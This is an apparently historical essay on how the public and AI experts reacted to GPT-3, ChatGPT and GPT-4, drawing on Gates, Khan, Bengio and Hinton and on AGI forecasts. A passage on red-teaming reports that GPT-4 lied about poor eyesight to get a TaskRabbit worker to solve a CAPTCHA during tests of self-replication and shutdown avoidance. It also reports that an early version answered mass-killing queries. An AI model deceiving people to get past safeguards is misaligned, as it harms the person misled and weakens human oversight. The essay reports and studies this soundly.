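Access to GPT-3 widened well before ChatGPT was released. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 by March 2021, so some people were probably reading its output without knowing it. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

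| | GPT-3, mid-2020 | API models, early 2022 | ChatGPT, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Applicants whom OpenAI approved | Developers in supported countries | Members of the public, free |
| How they used it | Wrote text for the model to continue | Could give plain instructions | Held a conversation |
| Underlying model | GPT-3 | GPT-3 and early GPT-3.5 models | GPT-3.5, with extra training on dialogue |
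| Main audience | Programmers and researchers | Programmers and businesses | Everyone |

The change from the second column to the third is more informative because the underlying model changed little. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model". John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said that the models scored about the same on standard tests but that ChatGPT was easier to access and use. Users could correct a misunderstanding in their next message, whereas an API user might have had to rewrite the prompt.

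However, Leike and Schulman were comparing ChatGPT with its immediate predecessors, not with the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had improved its models in between, so the difference in capability could still partly explain why 2020 was quieter. Capability explains much less of the change between early 2022, when developers had similar models but the public took little notice, and the weeks after ChatGPT's release.

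The people who knew the technology best did not expect the public's response to ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff worked with the models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world". Leike admitted that they did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn before reversing the decision. In the same report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that none of them had been "that enamored" of it. These accounts suggest that months of daily use had made the models seem ordinary, as research on familiarity would predict. OpenAI's employees are an unusual sample, though, since they had chosen to build the technology.

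A chat window did not guarantee success either. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* noted that BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released months before ChatGPT, had flopped. OpenAI's Liam Fedus thought ChatGPT would probably fail too, because he knew of so many failed attempts at a general chatbot. People seem to have needed both a convenient way to talk to a model and a model worth talking to.

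### Several differences at once

ChatGPT also reached far more people. Khaleej Times reported that it had more than 30 million users after two months, citing two people who knew the figures, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) repeated estimates of 100 million. If one user in 10,000 became alarmed enough to warn others in public, that would be five of 50,000 GPT-3 developers but 3,000 of 30 million ChatGPT users. GPT-3 might therefore have been just as alarming per user as ChatGPT and still have caused little public alarm.

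OpenAI also published the GPT-3 paper a few months into a pandemic, with a US presidential election approaching. In the later essay, Gwern described an unusually wide gulf between the best AI systems and the average one, and attributed it partly to COVID-19 "distracting everyone". The pandemic may also have crowded out news of GPT-3, though this is hard to test without a count of news stories. Readers still paid some attention to GPT-3, since the Guardian's column became one of the ten most-read pieces on the newspaper's website eight weeks before the election. The election also doesn't explain why the improved API models attracted so little notice in early 2022, although GPT-3 was no longer new by then.

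By late 2022 the public had also begun to play with other generative AI. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users of its image generator that September. Some people who tried ChatGPT in December had already seen a computer turn a sentence into a picture, which might have made them readier to believe that AI was advancing quickly, or harder to surprise.

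GPT-3's quiet reception is good evidence that the existence of a capable model is not enough to cause widespread concern. Given the events of 2022, ease of access and the chat format probably mattered a great deal. Those events don't show that hands-on use was the reason, because opening ChatGPT to everyone also greatly increased the number of screenshots, news stories and conversations about it. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with ChatGPT screenshots in the first days. Someone who saw a screenshot but never opened ChatGPT had as little direct experience of it as a Guardian reader had of GPT-3 in 2020, but probably knew somebody who had tried it.

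## What did people who saw GPT-4 early conclude?

A few people saw GPT-4 before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI began showing the model privately to partners, customers and outside testers in late summer 2022, about six months before GPT-4's release. Their reactions are useful because they came before the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. If seeing GPT-4 could frighten people without those warnings, some of this group should have been frightened.

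### A biology exam at Bill Gates's house

The best-known case is Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates wrote that in mid-2022 he challenged them to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit. The model had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He picked biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as memory, and he thought the job would take two or three years.

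Gates was blunter in *Sal Khan* (2023), an episode of his podcast Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates. Before he saw the demonstration, he had considered the model "kind of an idiot savant", and he expected to have three years to work on HIV and malaria before OpenAI met his challenge. But OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman got in touch in late August, and in early September they showed the model to about thirty people at his house.

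OpenAI's team gave GPT-4 60 multiple-choice questions, and it got 59 right. It also answered six open-ended questions, and an outside expert marked the exam and gave it a 5, the top score. The group then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given.

This was a demonstration, since OpenAI's staff operated the model and had known for months which exam to prepare for. Still, Gates had chosen the test, so they could not simply show whatever the model did best. Whether they met his condition about training is less clear. Sal Khan, who runs the online teaching charity Khan Academy, said on the podcast that OpenAI had asked for Khan Academy's biology questions to "either evaluate or train" the model. He did not say which OpenAI did, and training on similar questions would make the score less impressive.

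In another podcast, Microsoft Research's *How AI is reshaping the future of healthcare and medical research* (2025), Gates said the model got one question completely wrong that evening. It had done so well that the guests kept thinking the mistake must be theirs, but the cause was the model's weakness in mathematics. Someone alone with the model could have found this weakness that night by trying ten more sums.

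### Amazement without alarm

Gates called what he had seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands. It made him think about what AI could do for health, education and the climate. Willison noted in *The Age of AI has begun* that Gates's essay was mostly about philanthropy.

Gates discussed the possibility of machines escaping control, but wrote that the problem was "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances. He thought an AI that could do everything a human brain can might be a decade or a century away, and that none of the breakthroughs of the previous few months had brought it substantially closer.

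Gates knew the argument for catastrophe well. Two of the three books he said had shaped his thinking were Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter. So Gates in March 2023 is a counterexample to the idea that a capable model will frighten people who already know the argument. He associated the danger with machines that set their own goals, and GPT-4's high score in biology gave him no reason to think it did that. Its capability had greatly surprised him, but he did not conclude that the kind of AI he considered dangerous would arrive sooner.

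In a later interview, Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, Gates predicted that AI would reach superhuman levels, but he still described the policy issues as "mostly of a very positive nature", at least for office productivity.

Gates signed the extinction statement in May 2023, two months after his essay. Signing was compatible with the essay, because a person can think a risk deserves global attention without thinking it has just become more urgent. He sounded far more alarmed in August 2026, when he published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. Fried (2026) quoted him in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* as seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. Gates said he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he did not expect one.

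His reasons included job losses, cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Nearly four years had passed since the biology exam, so the demonstration alone cannot explain this change, although years of watching the models improve may have contributed. Gates thinks watching AI improve can worry people. *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026) quotes him attributing young people's negative feelings about AI to their heavy use of it, which lets them see "both the capabilities and the rate of improvement". He was writing about their job prospects, not about extinction.

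### Khan Academy and Microsoft

Khan saw a demonstration of GPT-4 before using it himself. He had tried to think of a use for GPT-3 at Khan Academy and found none. In the demonstration, OpenAI's staff showed him a biology question and asked him for the answer. He chose C, and so did GPT-4. Khan had the staff ask it to explain why C was right and why the other options were wrong, and finally to write ten similar questions. By the last request he was "almost shaking".

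OpenAI gave him access that weekend, and he stayed up talking to the model. He and his colleagues also found that it made false statements and mathematical errors. About 40 of his staff then experimented with it under confidentiality agreements. They argued about accuracy, cost, bias and privacy, which are ordinary concerns for a product meant for children, and went on to build a tutoring program called Khanmigo.

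Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, told the company's podcast that GPT-3 had seemed to him to parrot the web. A picture of an avocado-shaped chair, made by OpenAI's first image generator in 2021, persuaded him that such models could combine concepts, but he still thought they could not reason. He spent a year trying to prove mathematically that language models of this design never would. When he presented an example to Gates and to Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, Gates suggested trying it on GPT-4, which Gates had seen at home. The model solved it on the spot, which Bubeck said "changed my life".

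This is unusually good evidence that GPT-4's capabilities surprised Bubeck. He had committed beforehand to a definite claim of impossibility, and he brought his own test. A single success is enough to refute such a claim, provided the problem was not in the model's training data.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 and published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023. They made up odd tasks, such as writing code that draws a unicorn, because standard test questions might already have been in the training data. They often judged the results by eye. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI, though they also described failures at arithmetic and at planning ahead. Other researchers could not repeat the tests exactly, because OpenAI released a different version to the public.

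Within days of each other, Gates wrote that strong AI was no closer and the Microsoft team wrote that GPT-4 might show the beginnings of AGI. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The team was impressed by the range of things GPT-4 could do, while Gates was looking for a machine with its own goals.

Lee had also started out sceptical. He tested GPT-4 on the American medical licensing exam, among other things, and wrote a report of a couple of hundred pages, hardly sleeping for about a week. He believed that nearly everyone with access was going through something similar. According to the podcast's description, the book he then co-wrote about AI in medicine was "full of optimism". Khan and Lee both lost sleep over GPT-4, but by their own accounts the cause was not fear.

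Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on OpenAI's board until early March 2023, also had early access. He used GPT-4 to help write *Impromptu*, a largely hopeful book about what AI could do for people, published that month.

### People who looked for harm

OpenAI also recruited outside experts as a "red team", people who try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix it. According to the system card, the document on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4, more than 50 experts took part, from fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend). OpenAI noted in the card that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans.

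One of these tests was directly about loss of control. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help, and found them ineffective at it. But during the testing, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. This anecdote was more memorable and much more disturbing than the overall result, which was reassuring.

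Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, is the clearest example of a tester who was both impressed and alarmed by GPT-4. He first got the model through a customer preview programme, according to *From Poetry to Programming*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and later joined the red team. In another episode, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he called the early version "totally amoral". It answered testers who asked how to kill as many people as possible. He did not think this problem was new, but he thought it mattered more in such a powerful system.

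OpenAI later showed Labenz a version that was supposed to be safer, and he found it almost the same. He urged a member of OpenAI's board to try GPT-4, evidently believing that using the model would convince someone who had only heard about it. The popular explanation of the 2023 rise in concern is that using the models convinced many people in this way.

Labenz was alarmed by an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one the public used. OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model for safety and ease of use before releasing it (Fortune, 2023), and the public version refused many of the requests that had disturbed him. Subscribers in March 2023 therefore used a similarly capable model that had been trained out of much of its frightening behaviour. Labenz also became less worried about the company. *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) reports that he later learned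 OpenAI had done far more on safety than he had realised, and came to rate its leaders among the most thoughtful in the industry.

Dan Hendrycks, another member of the red team, was publicly worried by April, telling the Financial Times (2023) that plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services to book or order things, risked leaving humans "out of the loop". That is close to a concern about control, though it was about a new product feature, not GPT-4's intelligence. Hendrycks also directed the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following month. He had been working on catastrophic risk before he tested GPT-4, so the test cannot have been the origin of his concern. Looking for harm sometimes reassured people. A third tester told the newspaper that the model had kept pushing back when the tester tried hard to get it to recommend conversion therapy.

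### The rush of March 2023

Early access explains some of that month's publicity. Gates's essay appeared on 21 March, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*, a week after GPT-4's release. *Sparks* and Hoffman's book came out the same month, and Lee's book followed in April. People could publish so quickly because they had been using the model for months, and they had kept quiet about it until then. Khan's staff had signed confidentiality agreements, and Lee could share his long report with very few people. The release let all of them speak publicly at the same time, so a burst of commentary would have followed even if nobody had changed their mind that month.

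The burst was mostly enthusiastic, however, and early access explains the warnings much less well. Hendrycks's remarks appeared in April, after the pause letter. Labenz discussed his testing in May, in *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4* (2023), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter. His dealings with the board became widely known only in November, when, according to 80,000 Hours, he rushed out an interview after the board dismissed Altman.

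The pause letter lists its signatories' names and affiliations but not whether they had used GPT-4 privately. It is unclear how many had, or whether any of the Future of Life Institute's funders had. OpenAI and Microsoft guarded the model closely, so probably only a small minority of the early signatories had used it privately.

Early users did influence the letter in another way. Its drafters cited two papers on GPT-4 to support their warning, OpenAI's own and *Sparks*. A signatory who trusted the *Sparks* citation was relying on Microsoft researchers who had been thrilled by the model.

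The extinction statement has clearer links to early access, since Altman and Gates signed it and Hendrycks's organisation published it. But by then anyone with a subscription had been able to use GPT-4 for eleven weeks, so private access cannot explain the statement's timing.

### Ties and memories

| Person | Connection to OpenAI or to AI risk | Reaction on record |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | Co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's partner | Amazed and hopeful; much more alarmed by 2026 |
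| Sal Khan | Built a product on GPT-4 | Thrilled, with practical worries |
| Peter Lee | Headed Microsoft Research | Absorbed, then optimistic about medicine |
| Sébastien Bubeck | Worked at Microsoft, later at OpenAI | Astonished |
| Reid Hoffman | Sat on OpenAI's board | Optimistic |
| Nathan Labenz | Customer, then tester | Impressed and alarmed |
| Dan Hendrycks | Tester who ran a nonprofit on AI risk | Worried, as he had been before |

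These early users tended to find what they were looking for. Khan wanted a tutor and Lee wanted to know about medicine, while the testers' task was to find harm. OpenAI also chose who got early access, and it had obvious reasons to favour partners and likely customers. We can't estimate from seven people chosen this way what share of the public would have been frightened, but their reactions show that a person can be astonished by GPT-4, and even lose sleep over it, without fearing catastrophe.

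Commercial ties make the optimism harder to trust. Microsoft stood to gain from excitement about GPT-4, and someone who was privately terrified would have had good reason not to say so on a company podcast. But such ties don't always silence people. Gates raised the alarm in 2026, when his foundation was already working with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, according to The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent Periods'*.

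Another problem is that these accounts rely on memory. Gates first wrote that OpenAI met his challenge in "just a few months", but by 2025 he remembered it taking about six months. Business Insider moved the demonstration to August 2022 and said that he had watched ChatGPT, which did not yet exist. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) reports an interview in which Gates himself used the name ChatGPT when he told Altman he had not expected the technology "to get so good". Lee opened the Microsoft podcast by asking his guests for their "origin stories", which encourages people to remember a single turning point whether or not they had one.

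These doubts weaken the evidence that people who saw GPT-4 early were calm more than the evidence that they were surprised. Gates had set his challenge in advance, and Khan heard about it from OpenAI separately. Bubeck had done a year of work that pointed the other way. Nobody made a comparable record of how afraid they were in the autumn of 2022, so the evidence that most of them were not afraid comes from what they chose to say later.

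## What changed leading AI researchers' minds?

GPT-4 astonished Bill Gates and Sal Khan but did not frighten them. By the spring of 2023, though, two of the scientists whose research had led to it, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, were alarmed and warned that AI might escape human control. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award (often called the Nobel Prize of computing) with them, disagreed. All three had worked on neural networks, the webs of simple connected units inside modern chatbots.

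### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio gave the most detailed account in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and understood "intellectually" that a superhuman machine whose goals differed from people's could be dangerous. But he carried on with his work, thinking that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy large benefits long before then.

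His experience had helped keep him calm. For years, the AI systems in his laboratory had been so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found that it gave incoherent answers in unusual cases. This suggested to him that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. But within a month or two he had grown more and more impressed. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. Time reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, so his "visceral" reaction was gradual.

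GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, and Bengio interpreted this using knowledge that most users didn't have. He thought OpenAI had probably kept much the same underlying design and used more computing power and more or better data. He had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that such models lacked, so this much improvement without them suggested that the gap was smaller than he had believed. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that might close it. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

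A shorter timeline still isn't a belief in catastrophe, and Bengio got most of the rest from arguments.

| Step in Bengio's account | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A superhuman machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous | Russell's book |
| Chatbots have mastered language | His own use of ChatGPT |
| Their deliberate reasoning is improving | GPT-4, though he does not say how he tested it |
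| Human-level AI may be 5 to 20 years away | Inference from GPT-4's likely design and from his own research |
| Human-level AI would automatically become superhuman | A talk that Hinton gave in May 2023 |
| Somebody could cheaply turn a harmless chatbot into a dangerous one | Technical knowledge, and the example of AutoGPT, a program that made a chatbot pursue goals on the internet |
| Nobody knows how to keep an AI agent under control | Reading about AI safety |

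Bengio signed the pause letter in March, so Hinton's talk in May cannot have influenced that decision. He also mentions his further reading on safety only after the letter. Some of the reasons he gave in his August essay therefore probably strengthened a concern he already had, which makes the essay a better guide to what he believed in August than to what persuaded him in March.

### His explanation in 2025 and 2026

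Bengio told the story more simply in an April 2025 TED talk, published as *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. He recalled being with his grandson in January 2023, the boy playing with old toys while Bengio played with a new one, ChatGPT. "At some point" he realised that AI was moving faster than he had anticipated. The talk is consistent with the essay but condenses a winter of testing and second thoughts into one scene.

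Bengio's grandson matters more in later accounts of why Bengio changed his mind. In 2023 Bengio mentioned him towards the end of a long technical explanation. Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, based on a January 2026 interview, describe the change as more emotional than intellectual. Bengio had calculated that the boy would be 21 in twenty years and wondered whether he would have a life. Twenty years is also the upper end of Bengio's revised estimate for the arrival of human-level AI. Under his old estimate, the boy might have grown old before it arrived, so the revision meant that the problem could affect his own family and not only distant generations.

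In April 2026 Wiblin, a podcast host, asked Bengio why he had changed his mind. Bengio replied that he had known about the risk of losing control for more than a decade. He had read some AI safety research, and one of his students, David Krueger, was very worried. But he was "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off, because he was trying to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about it. He said that reason alone is weak against such a feeling, and that he needed another emotion, love for his children, to counter it. After ChatGPT he could no longer hide behind that belief. Hoping to be reassured, he talked to people who thought AI would be fine, but they did not convince him.

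On this account, he had long understood the argument, and after ChatGPT he no longer had an excuse to ignore it. That is close to the popular explanation, since the argument alone had not changed his mind for years. But ChatGPT had this effect because he already knew the argument, and it would not have affected someone who had never heard of the control problem in the same way.

More recently, he has become less worried about losing control of AI because of theoretical work. Fortune (2026) reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution. He wants to train AI to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without giving it goals of its own, and he told Wiblin that his confidence came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work. He now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a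 likelier disaster than unintended loss of control. He is not a neutral judge of his own training method, and critics doubt that it will be ready in time. Still, his fear of losing control eased while chatbots were becoming much more capable, which suggests that capability alone didn't determine it.

### Hinton's three reasons

Hinton was first surprised by PaLM, a large language model at Google, where he worked, that the public could not use. He tested it by asking why jokes were funny, because he thought a machine would need to understand a good deal to explain one. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), an interview broadcast on 9 May, he recalled being "slightly shocked" that PaLM could do it. He said this happened "a year or two ago", which means 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Using PaLM himself had surprised him, but he stayed at Google for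 another year or more.

The second reason Hinton gave PBS was how much knowledge chatbots contain. He estimated that a system like ChatGPT had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet contained thousands of times more common-sense facts than any person knows. By those rough figures, each of its connections would hold at least 100,000 times as much knowledge as each of the brain's. He took this as a strong sign that the machine had a better way of learning. The comparison is shaky, because a brain also uses its connections to see, move and keep the body alive, and because no person has read as much text as ChatGPT was trained on.

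His third reason was that copies of a model can share what they learn. Engineers can run the same model on 10,000 computers and give each copy different data. The copies can then share the changes to their connections, so each one learns what all the others learned. People can't do this, because no two brains have identical connections, so they have to explain things in sentences. Hinton estimated that machines can share trillions of bits a second and people only hundreds, a ratio of about ten billion to one. Bengio, who adopted the argument, gave a lower figure for human speech, 39 bits a second.

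A page of personal notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying that the idea grew out of his research at Google, where he was trying to design analog language models that would use much less power. This work made him appreciate the advantage of being digital, which nobody could discover by chatting with ChatGPT. The notes are weak evidence because they do not name the interview, but they are consistent with his statement to PBS that he had become convinced "a couple months ago".

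GPT-4 also came out around that time. We can't tell from Hinton's dates whether it prompted the argument, strengthened it or merely appeared while he was working it out.

### Which reason came first

Hinton has weighted these reasons differently in different interviews. When Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked him what had changed, Hinton began with PaLM's explanation of a joke. Lazarus nonetheless treated the comparison between brains and digital intelligence as central to Hinton's change of mind. Hinton said that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject, he had thought brains were better.

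In the same month, Hinton talked a good deal about GPT-4. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4 knew far more than a person but reasoned less well, and that the rate of progress was the reason to worry. Sara Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reported on a conference talk in which he said GPT-4 was starting to do common-sense reasoning, and then discussed how copies of a model share what they learn. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* also covered the conference and reported that he had changed his views after seeing the power of large language models, "especially GPT-4". A reader of that summary would reasonably conclude that GPT-4 had changed his mind.

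In October 2024, Fortune (2024) attributed Hinton's change of mind to a single cause, a chatbot explaining a joke he had made up. He gave a quite different account on a June 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Things changed "for the general population when ChatGPT came out", he said, but for him they changed when he realised that digital intelligence had an advantage over biological intelligence. In a later podcast, apparently from 2026, he again spoke of "a combination of two things" and began with the jokes, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. He added that Google's chatbots could explain jokes before OpenAI's could.

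The versions are compatible, since a person can have several reasons and mention whichever suits the question. But taken separately, they support different explanations for the rise in concern in 2023. The jokes support the view that hands-on use caused it, though use of PaLM rather than ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the copying argument supports the view that reasoning did. The PBS interview is probably the best guide because it is early and includes both.

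None of the three reasons shows that a more intelligent machine would do harm. Hinton's case for that relies on arguments that anyone could have made in 2010. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He had always assumed that superintelligence was far away and wished he had worried sooner. In the 2025 podcast, he acknowledged that other people had seen the risk twenty years earlier.

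His estimates of the danger don't seem to follow his experience of the systems either. When Lazarus pressed him for a figure in 2023, he suggested 50%, reasoning that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should treat them as equally likely. Two years later he often said 10 to 20%, and called it a gut feeling. Meanwhile he had become comfortable with the chatbots. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) reported that he admitted trusting GPT-4 more than he should. The newcomers in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment had also grown calmer about the chatbot but not about more speculative AI.

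### Hofstadter's public reversal

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had publicly mocked the idea that language models understood anything. In a podcast interview that circulated in the summer of 2023, he said that AI now terrified him and that he thought about it practically all the time. He had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but was now torn between five years and twenty.

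According to The Decoder, Hofstadter had never thought that a feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, could think deeply. He had built much of his theory of the self on loops, and he concluded that he had been naive. Because of his theory, he was much more surprised than someone with no opinion about network design would have been.

Hofstadter could instead have defended his theory by arguing that GPT-4 confirmed it. A chatbot takes its own earlier words as input before producing the next one, so the process as a whole contains a loop.

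The change was also less sudden than it looked. Hofstadter listed a series of earlier blows, including the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he could only have watched. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, opened her 2019 book on AI with a prologue called "Terrified", about a 2014 meeting at Google where Hofstadter spoke. He had already voiced in private at least some of the fear that people heard from him in 2023. He had also seen an interview with Hinton by then, so chatbots were not the only new influence on him.

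He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but much of his distress was about people becoming insignificant beside something far more intelligent, which could happen even if AI never harmed anyone. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the prospect "overwhelms me and depresses me".

### Experts who stayed unpersuaded

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and had once been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, knew this technology as well as anyone. On the 2025 podcast, Hinton summarized LeCun's view as being that people will always be in control because they build the machines and will build them to be obedient. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, attributes to LeCun the related argument that researchers understand their models too well for humanity to fear large, dark surprises. Hinton and Wright both disagree with LeCun and may have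 oversimplified his view.

GZERO Media described a narrower disagreement between LeCun and Bengio, over when the danger might arrive and whether industry can contain it. Bengio maintains that they agree the danger is possible. ChatGPT's fluent answers did little to show whether industry can contain it, so LeCun could find them impressive without changing his conclusion.

Wright objects that the recent history of AI is full of surprises. Language models learned to write computer code before anyone set out to refine that skill. They also became good at inferring what people think. The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested this with questions modelled on classic ones, and found that GPT-3 answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 95%. Wright argues that such machines might come to understand people better than people understand them. These surprises are good evidence against the claim that researchers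 can foresee what their models will do, but weaker evidence of catastrophe, since an unexpected skill can be harmless or easy to control.

Mitchell raises a more basic doubt, about whether the systems are as capable as they seem. In a 2023 article in *Science*, she argued that a model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, because the test is flawed, or because the model can use a shortcut that does not require understanding. Kosinski guarded against the first problem by having research assistants write new questions, and Hinton made up at least one of his jokes. But a new question or joke can follow an old pattern, so neither precaution rules out a shortcut.

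Bengio, Mitchell and LeCun could therefore interpret the same good answer from GPT-4 differently. To Bengio, it meant that AI was overcoming a barrier he had written papers about. It led Mitchell to ask what had been in the training data. LeCun could accept that GPT-4 had the ability and still deny that it threatened anyone. In the chain from access to public action, Mitchell stops at surprise over the model's capabilities, while LeCun objects mostly to the later step from powerful AI to catastrophe.

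Mitchell's case also shows that a warning from a trusted colleague was not always enough to change an expert's mind. She heard Hofstadter's fears in person years before most people read about them, and she did not come to share them.

### How reliable the stories are

Interviewers tend to ask for a turning point. When PBS asked Hinton whether there had been "a tipping point", he answered that there were several ingredients. Other interviewees do name one, and a journalist with room for one sentence will usually choose the joke over an explanation of connection strengths. Bengio has complained about similar coverage. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

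Memory can also distort later accounts, so the essay Bengio wrote within nine months of ChatGPT's release deserves more weight than what he said on stage in 2025 or on a podcast in 2026. There is also some independent evidence of what he thought before ChatGPT. Wiblin reminded him that in 2019 he had called fears of losing control "ridiculous" in *The New York Times*. Bengio disputed parts of this and thought the word applied to the scenario in the *Terminator* films, but agreed that he had considered the danger remote. So he did change his mind, though it is unclear exactly when.

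The date Hinton spoke out is a poor guide to when he became afraid. He told Lazarus that he left Google partly because he was 75 and found technical work harder, and partly because anyone who works for a company censors himself. So he might have been worried for months before May 2023. But when PBS asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really."

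Bengio thinks that emotion and self-interest affect people on both sides, including himself. In his essay, he warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's beliefs, and of self-serving bias. In 2026 he attributed his earlier calm to wanting to feel good about his work. Wiblin pointed out that sceptics make the opposite accusation, that people who fear AI have read too much science fiction or want their safety research to matter. Either accusation may be true of some people, but neither shows whether AI is dangerous. Bengio's account is more useful for the history of 2023 because he was describing himself, and unflatteringly.

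Bengio and Hinton's agreement is stronger evidence than one researcher's testimony, but weaker than two independent testimonies would be. Time quotes Bengio as saying that they came to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which makes it less likely that one simply persuaded the other. But they had similar training and had watched the same technology improve, and by August Bengio was using Hinton's argument about digital machines.

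Famous researchers who changed their minds are also an unrepresentative sample. The press covers a pioneer who renounces his life's work, but not a researcher who tries GPT-4, finds it useful and goes back to work, so only surveys can show how common such changes were among AI researchers. Familiarity with the technology can't explain which of the three Turing laureates became alarmed, because all three knew it well.

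## Did chatbots make forecasters expect AGI sooner?

Yoshua Bengio shortened his timeline after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but he is one researcher. Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus and AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts estimated when AGI would arrive both before and after the chatbots appeared, and both groups came to expect it a good deal sooner. Most of the change on Metaculus came months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though, while the researchers' estimates hardly moved until afterwards.

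### What Metaculus means by AGI

Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus. The site combines them into a running estimate and scores the forecasters once the outcome is clear. For a question about when AGI will arrive, the estimate is a median date, meaning the forecasters as a group think AGI is as likely to come before that date as after it.

Metaculus has two such questions. The easier one is about "weakly general AI". In its original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* requires a single system to do four things:

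- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
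- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, which excludes four specialised programs bundled together.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, describes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine. The system also needs expert knowledge of many subjects and enough robotic skill to assemble something complicated from instructions.

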